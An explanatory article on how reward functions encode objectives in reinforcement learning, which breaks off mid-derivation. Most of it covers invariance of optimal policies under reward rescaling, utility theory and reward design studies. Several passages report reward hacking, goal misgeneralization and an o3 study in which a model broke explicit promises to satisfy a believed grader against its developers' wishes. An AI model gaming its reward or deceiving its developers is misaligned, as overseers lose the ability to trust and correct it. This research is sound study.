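# How reward functions encode an objective, and why only relative rewards shape the best policy

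## Rewards, returns and the best policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things and receiving a number, the reward, after each step. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function is the rule that produces the rewards. Engineers usually write this rule by hand for a game or a robot, while developers of language models often fit it to people's judgements of the model's answers. In both cases the reward function expresses the task in numbers, and in the basic set-up the agent gets no other description of the task.

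### The parts of the problem

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in some state, meaning a description of its situation, and takes an action. It then moves to a next state, which is called a transition, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this last condition as a requirement on the description rather than on the world. For example, if a vase broke five minutes ago and that still affects what happens next, the state has to include the fact that the vase is broken.

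A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each step from one state to the next. Engineers often write it as R(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state, so that the reward can depend on the outcome of the step. For example, the same move down a corridor can earn a different reward depending on whether the robot breaks a vase. The reward computation counts as part of the environment, even when it runs on hardware inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

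A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel stands at a junction in a house and has three options. The short route takes 2 steps and has a 10% chance of breaking a vase. The long route takes 5 steps and is safe. The robot can also park, which immediately ends the episode (one complete run of the task) with no reward. Delivery by either route gives a reward of 10, each step gives −1, and breaking a vase gives −B, with B set to 20 for now.

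### The total is what counts

The agent's objective is the return, the total reward along one course of events. If R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the third step counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward on the first. With γ = 1, there is no discounting and the return is the sum of the rewards.

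Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience. In a task that never ends, a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step and one that receives 2 both have an infinite undiscounted return, so their returns can't be used to rank them. With γ = 0.9, the endless stream of 1s has a return of exactly 10. The robot's task ends, so the example omits discounting. By convention, everything after the end of an episode is worth zero.

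The discount factor is as much a part of the objective as the rewards are. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent chooses over and over, without end, between going left, which earns 1 at once and 0 on the way back, and going right, which earns 0 at once and 2 on the way back. With these rewards fixed, left is best at γ = 0, right is best at γ = 0.9, and the two tie at γ = 0.5.

A good agent considers later rewards as well as the next one. At the junction, the first step along either route earns −1 and parking earns 0, so a robot that considered only the next reward (γ = 0) would park every time and never deliver anything. Taking the −1 steps is worthwhile because the route ends with a reward of 10.

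The expected return from a state can also be less than the immediate reward there. In a grid world from Sutton and Barto, one square gives a reward of 10 but moves the agent near the edge of the grid, where bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the expected return from that square is only 8.8. Another square gives a reward of 5 but has an expected return of 5.3, because it moves the agent to a better position.

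When the return depends on chance, we use its average, called the expected return. On the short route, the robot's return is 8 in nine runs out of ten (10 for delivery, less 2 for the steps) and −12 in the other run, when the vase breaks, so the expected return is 6.

| Option | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 (90%) or −12 (10%) | 10 − 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 6 |
| Long route | 5 (always) | 10 − 5 = 5 |
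| Park | 0 (always) | 0 |

An optimal policy is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy from every starting state. A problem with finitely many states, actions and rewards always has at least one optimal policy, and may have several. Here the robot should take the short route, because its expected return is 1 higher than that of the next best option. The long route never goes badly, but this gives it no additional advantage, because a bad run affects the comparison only by lowering the expected return.

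Other fields use the same arithmetic under different names. Control engineers minimise a cost, which is the return with its sign flipped, and economists maximise expected utility. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats all of these as ways of scoring, and so ranking, policies, and points out that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the score it optimises. A better algorithm will find the wrong policy faster if the score ranks that policy highest.

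### Action values and the Bellman equation

Listing every course of events works for a robot with three options. For anything larger one needs a way to judge a single action without spelling out the whole future, and the action value provides it. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. When the policy afterwards is an optimal one, the action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

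Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. The "max" picks out the best action a′ available in s′. An action's value is thus the reward it brings on this step plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Q appears on both sides of the equation, but in a task that ends, one can solve for it by starting from the end and working backwards.

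On the long route, the last step earns −1 for the step and 10 for delivering the parcel, so it is worth 9. Each earlier step is worth 1 less than the one after it, which gives 8, 7, 6 and finally 5 for the first step from the junction. On the short route, suppose the vase stands beside the second step. That step is worth −1 + 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the first step is worth −1 + 7 = 6. The action values at the junction are therefore 6 for the short route, 5 for the long route and 0 for parking. These equal the expected returns in the table because each choice at the junction determines the rest of the trip.

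Once the agent has these values, it can achieve the best long-run behaviour by taking the action with the largest Q in each state. It does not need to look further ahead, because Q already accounts for later rewards. The agent only compares these values with each other, so if all the robot's rewards are multiplied by ten, it still takes the short route. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" has no meaning on its own and acquires one only through the preferences it helps to express.

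For finite problems with γ below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, but computing it can be impractical. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. In practice, engineers therefore train a neural network to approximate the action values, or the policy itself, from experience. The trained system may approach the optimal policy but still differ from it in important ways.

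### What people mean by "the goal"

"The robot's goal" can refer to what the designer wants, to the reward function, or to what the trained robot ends up pursuing. People often switch between these meanings. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes nearly the same distinction between the task the designer has in mind, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

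In the example, the designer wants parcels delivered reasonably fast without damage to the house or its contents. The reward function gives 10 for a delivery, −1 for each step and −20 for breaking a vase. It leaves out lamps and the cat, so running over the cat doesn't lower the return. The −20 may also be the wrong penalty for the vase. The written reward is a proxy reward, a stand-in for one that would express what the designer wants. Where the two differ, an agent can score well by behaving in a way the designer would hate, which is known as reward hacking.

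What a trained system pursues can differ from its reward function. This difference is easier to miss because the theory seems to rule it out by defining the optimal policy as the one that maximises expected return. That definition doesn't apply to whatever network training produces, so experiments are needed to find out what the network pursues.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which reaching a coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same return in every training level, so the rewards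 didn't favour one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

That 2% figure fits a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour in a fraction α of training situations, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at the proxy policy. The theorem doesn't show that it will; that depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

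The behaviour an agent learns also depends on its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one shape first and then on another. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects they had not encountered together. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second reward function did not involve. Two agents whose latest training used the same rewards could therefore prefer different objects.

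Large language models have a version of the trouble seen in mazes, even though they can read a task description. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They further trained copies of the model on made-up documents. One set described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in the run followed what it believed the grader rewarded, against what it believed its developers wanted. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and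 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training, and that agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The o3 measurements are in some tension with this argument but don't refute it, because they cannot distinguish a model that cares about the grader's approval from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. They do suggest that beliefs about reward can become part of what a trained system acts on, so neither "it maximises reward" nor "reward is only a training tool" fully describes the relation between rewards and learned goals.

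Outer alignment is the match between the objective designers train a system on and what they want. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) sets a stricter test. An objective passes only if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would have aims that, pursued as well as possible, would not lead to behavior people would judge bad or dangerous.

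The term "outer alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which contrasts it with inner alignment, the match between the training objective and the objective a learned system uses when it searches for what to do. The CoinRun failure was, broadly, a failure of learning, because the rewards were fine.

Comparing expected returns helps to tell whether a problem lies in the rewards or in the training. Suppose the owner of the house would much rather wait than risk the vase, but the robot keeps taking the short route. The short route has an expected return of 6 and the long route 5, so the short route is the best policy under these rewards. More training will only reinforce it, and somebody has to change the rewards. If the robot instead stays at the junction all day, where it earns 0 when it could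 earn 6, the rewards already favour delivery and the training needs checking.

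## Which features of a reward function the best policy depends on

Many changes to a reward function leave the best policy the same. Doubling every reward does, and so does adding 5 to every reward in a task that never ends. But a small change to a single reward can make a different policy the best one.

### Multiplying and shifting every reward

Take an endless task with a discount factor γ below 1, and replace every reward R by aR + b, where a and b are fixed numbers and a is greater than zero. (Here a stands for a multiplier, not an action.) Along any one course of events, the return G becomes

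(aR₁ + b) + γ(aR₂ + b) + γ²(aR₃ + b) + … = aG + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = aG + b/(1 − γ)

The series 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An action value is an average of returns, so for any fixed policy each action value Q becomes aQ + b/(1 − γ).

The optimal action values change in the same way, but showing this takes one more step, because the optimal policy might itself have changed. The Bellman optimality equation settles the matter. If every new action value is aQ + b/(1 − γ), then the new reward for a step plus the discounted value of the best next action is

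aR + b + γ × [a × max Q + b/(1 − γ)] = a × [R + γ × max Q] + b/(1 − γ)

because b + γb/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ). The average of the right-hand side over the possible next states is aQ + b/(1 − γ) again. The new values therefore satisfy the new equation, and in a finite problem with γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. The argument works only for positive a, because otherwise the largest Q would not stay the largest after the multiplication.

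Now suppose two actions in the same state have values Q₁ and Q₂. After the change, their difference is a(Q₁ − Q₂), because the constant b/(1 − γ) cancels. Since a is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so the agent ranks its actions in every state as before. The gap between the best action and the next best is a times as large, but the best policy depends only on which action has the highest value.

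When γ is close to 1, the constant can be far larger than the differences in return that determine the best policy. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a cycle, where one step earns 3 and the other two earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns from the three states are about 101, 99 and 100. Subtracting the average reward, 1, from every reward lowers each return by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, leaving about 1, −1 and 0. Such a constant doesn't change the best policy, but in the paper's experiments standard learning algorithms performed much worse when the rewards included a large constant.

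Adding a constant b to every reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if no episode ever ends or all episodes have the same number of steps. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, this shift adds b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) to every return, whatever the agent does. The condition fails when the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts, as the delivery robot's do. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the expected return of the two-step route from 6 to 8 and that of the five-step route from 5 to 10, so taking the five-step route becomes the best policy.

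Multiplying rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged without any such condition, as long as the same number multiplies every reward. Multiplying only the delivery reward by ten would make a parcel worth many more steps than before.

### What a negative multiplier does

If a is negative, a(Q₁ − Q₂) has the opposite sign to Q₁ − Q₂, so the policy that had the highest expected return now has the lowest. Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to a doctoral thesis, proves that multiplying all rewards by a constant c does not change the policy, and notes that this holds only if c > 0. With a multiplier of −1, the delivery robot would get −10 for a delivery, 1 for each step and 20 for breaking the vase. Its options would be worth −6, −5 and 0, so it should park.

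OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a bug, introduced when the code was reorganised, flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers were training GPT‑2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a positive tone, with rewards based on which of four continuations human labellers chose as best. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the sign flipped, the model quickly learned to write only that. They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

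A flipped reward would usually have produced incoherent text, as OpenAI points out. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that lowers the total when the model's writing drifts from the original GPT‑2's. If r is the score learned from the labellers and K is the penalty, the researchers wanted to maximise r − K. Reversing this gives −r + K, which rewards drift as well as low scores, so the text becomes incoherent. Flipping the penalty's sign as well gives −r − K, which is probably what the code computed. This favours the lowest-scoring text that is still fluent English.

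The ratings still accurately recorded what the labellers disliked, but because the sign was reversed, training made the model produce more of it. OpenAI suggested a safeguard, like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would have let any labeller stop the run.

### Utilities have no natural zero or unit

Economists had long chosen a and b freely when Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which changes to a reward function preserve the best policy. They described the positive linear change as "familiar from utility theory", which gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that a person prefers the option with the higher average utility.

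Ordinalist economists wanted to stop treating utility as a quantity and keep only the order of the outcomes. This would have ruled out averaging, because there is no sensible average of "first" and "third". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, credits Frank Ramsey with solving this problem in 1926 by pointing out that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more about their utilities than the order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

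Their method assigns utility 0 to a person's worst outcome and utility 1 to the best. For any outcome x in between, the person chooses between x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The person takes x when p is small and the gamble when p is large, and at some value of p the two are equally good. The gamble's average utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of x must equal that value of p.

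Apart from the starting values of 0 and 1, every number here comes from the person's preferences. If we started with 32 and 212 instead, an outcome with utility p would have utility 32 + 180p, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers give different numbers for the same temperature. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles satisfy their axioms, any two sets of utilities that fit those choices differ only by a positive affine map, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

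It follows that "twice as good" has no meaning on a utility scale. Utilities of 4 and 8 become 14 and 18 if we add 10 to both, and the second is no longer double the first. Ratios of differences do have a meaning. In the expression

[u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

the added constant cancels within each difference, and the multiplier cancels between the top and the bottom. If the ratio is 0.7, then moving from the worst outcome to x is worth 70% of the move from the worst to the best. The person would accept the gamble in place of x only if it offered at least a 70% chance of the best outcome.

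Abel and Ho's view that a reward has no meaning on its own rests partly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. In a task with many steps, an outcome is a whole course of events, so the return serves as the utility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preferences between gambles over courses of events determine the reward function up to a positive rescaling and changes that add the same constant to every return. These preferences also don't determine the rewards for steps the agent can never reach.

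Adding b to every reward in an endless task is one way to add a constant to every return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that every way of doing so is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. Adding b to every reward is the case in which Φ equals −b/(1 − γ) everywhere.

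### Two reward values, then three

Many reward functions use only two numbers, r for good states and a smaller number s for all the others. Each of these functions equals r − s times the function that gives 1 for good states and 0 for the rest, plus s. In an endless discounted task, all such functions with the same good states therefore have the same best policies, whether the two numbers are 10 and 9, 10 and 0, or a million and minus a million.

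The return equals s/(1 − γ) plus (r − s) times the discounted number of steps spent in good states. So for any r > s, the best policy maximises the discounted time in good states. The designer changes the best policy only by choosing which states count as good and how much to discount. Even with a penalty of a million for every bad state, an agent with only two reward values should take exactly the same risks as it would with rewards of 1 and 0.

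A third value changes this. Call the three rewards best, middle and worst. We can always rescale and shift them so that the best becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0, and the middle one then becomes

m = (middle − worst) / (best − worst)

No further rescaling or shift can remove m, so m is the only number that matters besides the choice of states and γ. In general, a reward function with n different values has n − 2 such numbers.

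Suppose an agent chooses between getting the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst, and both options take the same number of steps. The coin flip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent should prefer the certain outcome only if m > 0.5.

| Best | Middle | Worst | m | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | Coin flip |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | Certain outcome |
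| 100 | 97 | 90 | 0.7 | Certain outcome |
| 1 | −2 | −9 | 0.7 | Certain outcome |

The reward functions in the last two rows differ only by a shift of 99. Those in the first two rows have the same order and the same highest and lowest rewards, but their best policies differ. At m = 0.5 the agent is indifferent. If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability p instead of one half, the agent is indifferent at m = p, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

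The size of the middle reward can also matter when nothing is left to chance. Humphrys gives an example with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃ and two actions. The patient action leads to r₃ four times, then r₁ once, then r₂ forever. The steady action leads to r₂ at every step. The steady action is better as long as its advantage over the first four steps outweighs its disadvantage on the fifth:

(1 + γ + γ² + γ³)(r₂ − r₃) > γ⁴(r₁ − r₂)

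Increasing r₁ while holding the other two rewards fixed eventually makes the patient action better. With γ = 0.9, r₃ = 0 and r₂ = 1, the switch happens when r₁ is about 6.24. Increasing r₁ from 6 to 7 therefore changes the best policy, even though the three rewards stay in the same order. On the scale from 0 to 1, that increase lowers m from about 0.17 to 0.14, past the indifference point at 0.16.

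When developers fit a reward function to human judgements of which of two outcomes is better, even error-free answers show only that the middle outcome ranks between the other two. More comparisons won't reveal whether m is 0.4 or 0.6. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy in an environment that involves chance.

Labellers who make mistakes can, oddly enough, provide more information. In a common statistical model, the probability that a labeller prefers a course of events with return G₂ to one with return G₁ is

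1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁)))

where a larger β means a more reliable labeller. With β = 5 and m = 0.6, the labeller picks the middle outcome over the worst 95% of the time, and the best over the middle 88% of the time. With m = 0.4, the two percentages change places. The error rates therefore reveal how far apart the outcomes are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the errors following exactly this formula and on having unlimited data.

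### Which differences decide the policy

The best policy depends on the differences in expected return between the actions available in the same state. The shorthand "only relative rewards matter" can mislead people into comparing the rewards of two states in isolation.

Delivery earns the robot 10 on both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The short route saves three steps, which adds 3 to its total. Breaking the vase loses 20 points, but the short route has only a 10% chance of breaking it, so the risk subtracts just 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average. The short route is therefore better by 1. Raising the reward for delivery to 1,000 would leave that difference at 1 and only make parking worse relative to delivering.

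A large difference in reward can have no effect on the best policy. If a reward function added 100 only on sunny days, the robot's best policy would stay the same, because its actions don't affect the weather. Small differences can add up over time. When γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 at every step, forever, is worth 10, more than a single extra reward of 5 now.

Since only the averages matter, a designer can also move reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose the robot loses 2 points each time it walks past the vase and nothing extra if the vase breaks. With a 10% risk of breaking it, the average loss is the same as with a 20-point penalty for breakage, so the short route is still worth 6. For a fixed environment, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists all the changes that keep every policy in the same order. They are positive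 rescaling, potential-based shaping, moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average, and combinations of these.

Keeping only the best policies the same allows many more changes. Lowering the value of the long route from 5 to −1,000 leaves the short route best, and so does raising it to 5.9. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. A new reward function R₂ has the same best policies as the old one if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every action,

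average of [R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(current state)

with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value of each state, so this is the Bellman equation with the old best actions still winning. The order of the other policies can matter in practice, because training may stop at one that isn't the best. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order.

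All these equivalences except rescaling and shaping depend on the environment's probabilities. The 20-point penalty for breaking the vase and the 2-point penalty for walking past it were interchangeable in the first house, but they lead to different best routes in a house where the short route has a 50% chance of breaking the vase. With the breakage penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 2 − 10 = −2, so the robot should take the long one. With the penalty for walking past, the short route is still worth 6 and remains the best.

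Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider all the reward functions that differ from the true one only in how they divide reward among an action's possible results, with the action's average reward in the training environment unchanged. If the probabilities of those results are different in a new environment, then for any average rewards we choose for the affected actions, one of these functions produces them. So even unlimited data that can't be used to distinguish these functions offers no guarantee about the new environment.

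*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) studies which terms a designer can add to any reward function without changing the best policies, even when the environment's probabilities are unknown. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the added term on its own must leave all policies tied. Potential-based shaping does this in an endless discounted task. Replacing the breakage penalty with a penalty for walking past the vase amounts to adding a term that does not leave all policies tied, because in the second house that term alone would favour the short route. A designer who wants one reward function to work in several houses should attach the penalty to the broken vase, so that the expected penalty for the short route rises and falls with the risk of breakage.

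## From a stated goal to a reward function that can express it

Penalising the broken vase rather than the walk past it follows Sutton and Barto's general rule that the reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". If a designer rewards the delivery robot for turning left at the junction, it will turn left even in a house where the parcel has to go right. If the designer rewards delivering the parcel instead, the robot can choose its own route and may find a better one than the designer had in mind.

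Turning a stated goal into a list of outcomes with numbers attached takes more work. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for non-experts in reinforcement learning and illustrates it with a car that carries passengers.

### From objectives to weights

The designer lists everything the car should do, then asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic and construction sites matters because it saves time, so "minimise time" replaces both items. The designer keeps asking why until there is no more basic reason to find.

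Some of the resulting objectives can't go directly into a reward function. No instrument measures passenger discomfort, for example, so the designer looks for outcome variables, which are measurable stand-ins for the objectives.

| Initial objectives | Fundamental objectives | Outcome variables |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
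| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

Peak acceleration is a weak stand-in for collisions. A car decelerates violently when it hits a wall but slows down very little when it hits a pedestrian, so peak acceleration would barely register one of the worst things the car can do. When an agent can exploit a stand-in, Shi and Knox recommend using several different ones, so that the agent can do well on all of them only by behaving roughly as intended. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, the designer splits it into more concrete parts. If the stand-in can't be observed during training, the designer uses one of its causes instead.

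The list is usually longer than it needs to be, and every variable costs something to measure. To shorten the list, the designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose hard braking and sharp turning are the only causes of discomfort in the diagram. If measuring discomfort with a passenger questionnaire costs 10 units and measuring braking and turning with sensors costs 1 unit each, the cheapest way to cover discomfort is to use both sensor readings, at a cost of 2. For larger diagrams, finding the cheapest cover is equivalent to the minimum cut problem for networks, which computers solve quickly.

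This step is in some tension with the advice to reward outcomes, because braking is part of how the car drives. A penalty on braking can stand in for discomfort only as long as braking affects passengers as it did when the designer chose the penalty. The penalty for walking past the vase failed in the second house for the same reason, so measuring the outcome itself is safer where practical.

Finally, the designer needs weights. The total reward for a trip is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the values of the chosen variables. Because positive rescaling changes nothing, only the ratios of the weights matter. To find these, the designer compares pairs of made-up trips. Preferring trip A to trip B means that

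w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + … + wₙ(xₙᴬ − xₙᴮ) ≥ 0

which rules out all the weights on the wrong side of a plane. The algorithm chooses each new pair so that its plane passes through the centre of the region that remains.

When only time and money matter, each answer halves the range of possible exchange rates between them. Suppose a minute saved is worth between $0 and $2. Trip A takes 20 minutes and costs $20, while trip B takes 30 minutes and costs $10. A designer who prefers A values ten minutes at $10 or more, so a minute is worth between $1 and $2. The next question tests $1.50 a minute. After seven answers, the range is less than 2 cents wide. It narrows toward the indifference point, the exchange rate at which the two trips are equally good. With n variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the error the designer will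 tolerate.

Because every question splits the region that is still open, no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. If a minute is really worth 80 cents to the designer but they pick trip A by accident, every later answer will push the estimate down towards $1 but never below it.

Shi and Knox give the method and its theory but no experiment. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a similar method, in which one language model plays a stakeholder, another plays a facilitator, and they draft the variables together. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two variables, collects judgments of which is better, and fits the weights to those judgments. The tasks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to diabetes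 patients and driving on a highway. The resulting reward functions matched the true reward function's ranking of courses of events more closely than reward functions that a language model wrote directly. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward function often worked no better than giving it none. The judgments came from the true reward function or from a language model, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people's judgments.

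### How experts write reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people work, giving each an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Most of the participants were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

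The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is for the agent to not be hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the goal directly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

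When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions had a best policy that was also best for the task. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the experts had failed to encode the task.

One participant, P25, judged it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and gave that state a reward of 1.0. Being both was worst, at −1.0. P25 thought thirst was worse than hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. This ranking is plausible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

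A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller version of the grid, and the agent reaches it before becoming thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way out, about 9 × 1.0 while it eats, and 9 × (−1.0) on the way back to the water. The total is 2.7 over 27 steps, compared with 8.1 for standing at the water for the same time. The trip earns even less if the agent becomes thirsty early.

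In the study, 83% of participants set rewards as P25 did, by asking how good each situation was. A learning algorithm adds up the rewards, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in forever can earn more in total than a very good one that it reaches only occasionally. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5. P23's reward function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

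The experts also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues checked this for the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward function they had dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20, for example, dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 on the true goal with one algorithm and submitted a reward function that scored 1,031.

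A larger computational experiment by Booth and colleagues supports this. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true goal. When they changed only the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, but that change also alters the objective, so the learning-rate result is cleaner evidence. They recommend keeping two reward functions, one that defines the task and measures success, and another that the designer can tune to help the algorithm learn. All these results come from one simple task, but if experts get its reward function wrong, they are unlikely to do better on harder tasks.

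Language models can now design reward functions by trial and error. They write several, train an agent on each, keep the best and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and shows one round in which eight reward functions for pressing a button led to success rates between 0% and 89%. But this process can be only as good as the score used to choose the best reward function. On a benchmark with simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed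 on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### A goal that no reward function expresses

Most participants in Hungry Thirsty missed the right rewards, although they existed. Some goals have no right rewards, contrary to the reward hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

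Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by separating the goal from the rewards. A designer, Alice, has a goal and must write rewards for a learner, Bob. Her goal might be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should have a higher expected return than every policy outside the set. It might also be a ranking of policies or of sequences of events. Her rewards must be Markov, which means that they depend only on the current step, as do all the reward functions discussed so far. The researchers proved that each type of goal includes some that no Markov reward function can express.

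For example, suppose a robot moves between the kitchen and the hall, and its actions don't affect which room comes next. In each room it can sing or keep quiet. The owner wants it to sing in exactly one of the two rooms and doesn't care which.

Because the robot's actions don't affect its movements, every policy visits the kitchen equally often, and the same is true of the hall. The expected return is therefore the sum of a part earned in the kitchen and a part earned in the hall. Let K₁ be the kitchen part if the robot sings there and K₀ the kitchen part if it keeps quiet, and define H₁ and H₀ in the same way for the hall. The acceptable policies have returns K₁ + H₀ and K₀ + H₁, while the unacceptable ones have returns K₁ + H₁ and K₀ + H₀. The owner needs

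K₁ + H₀ > K₁ + H₁, so H₀ > H₁

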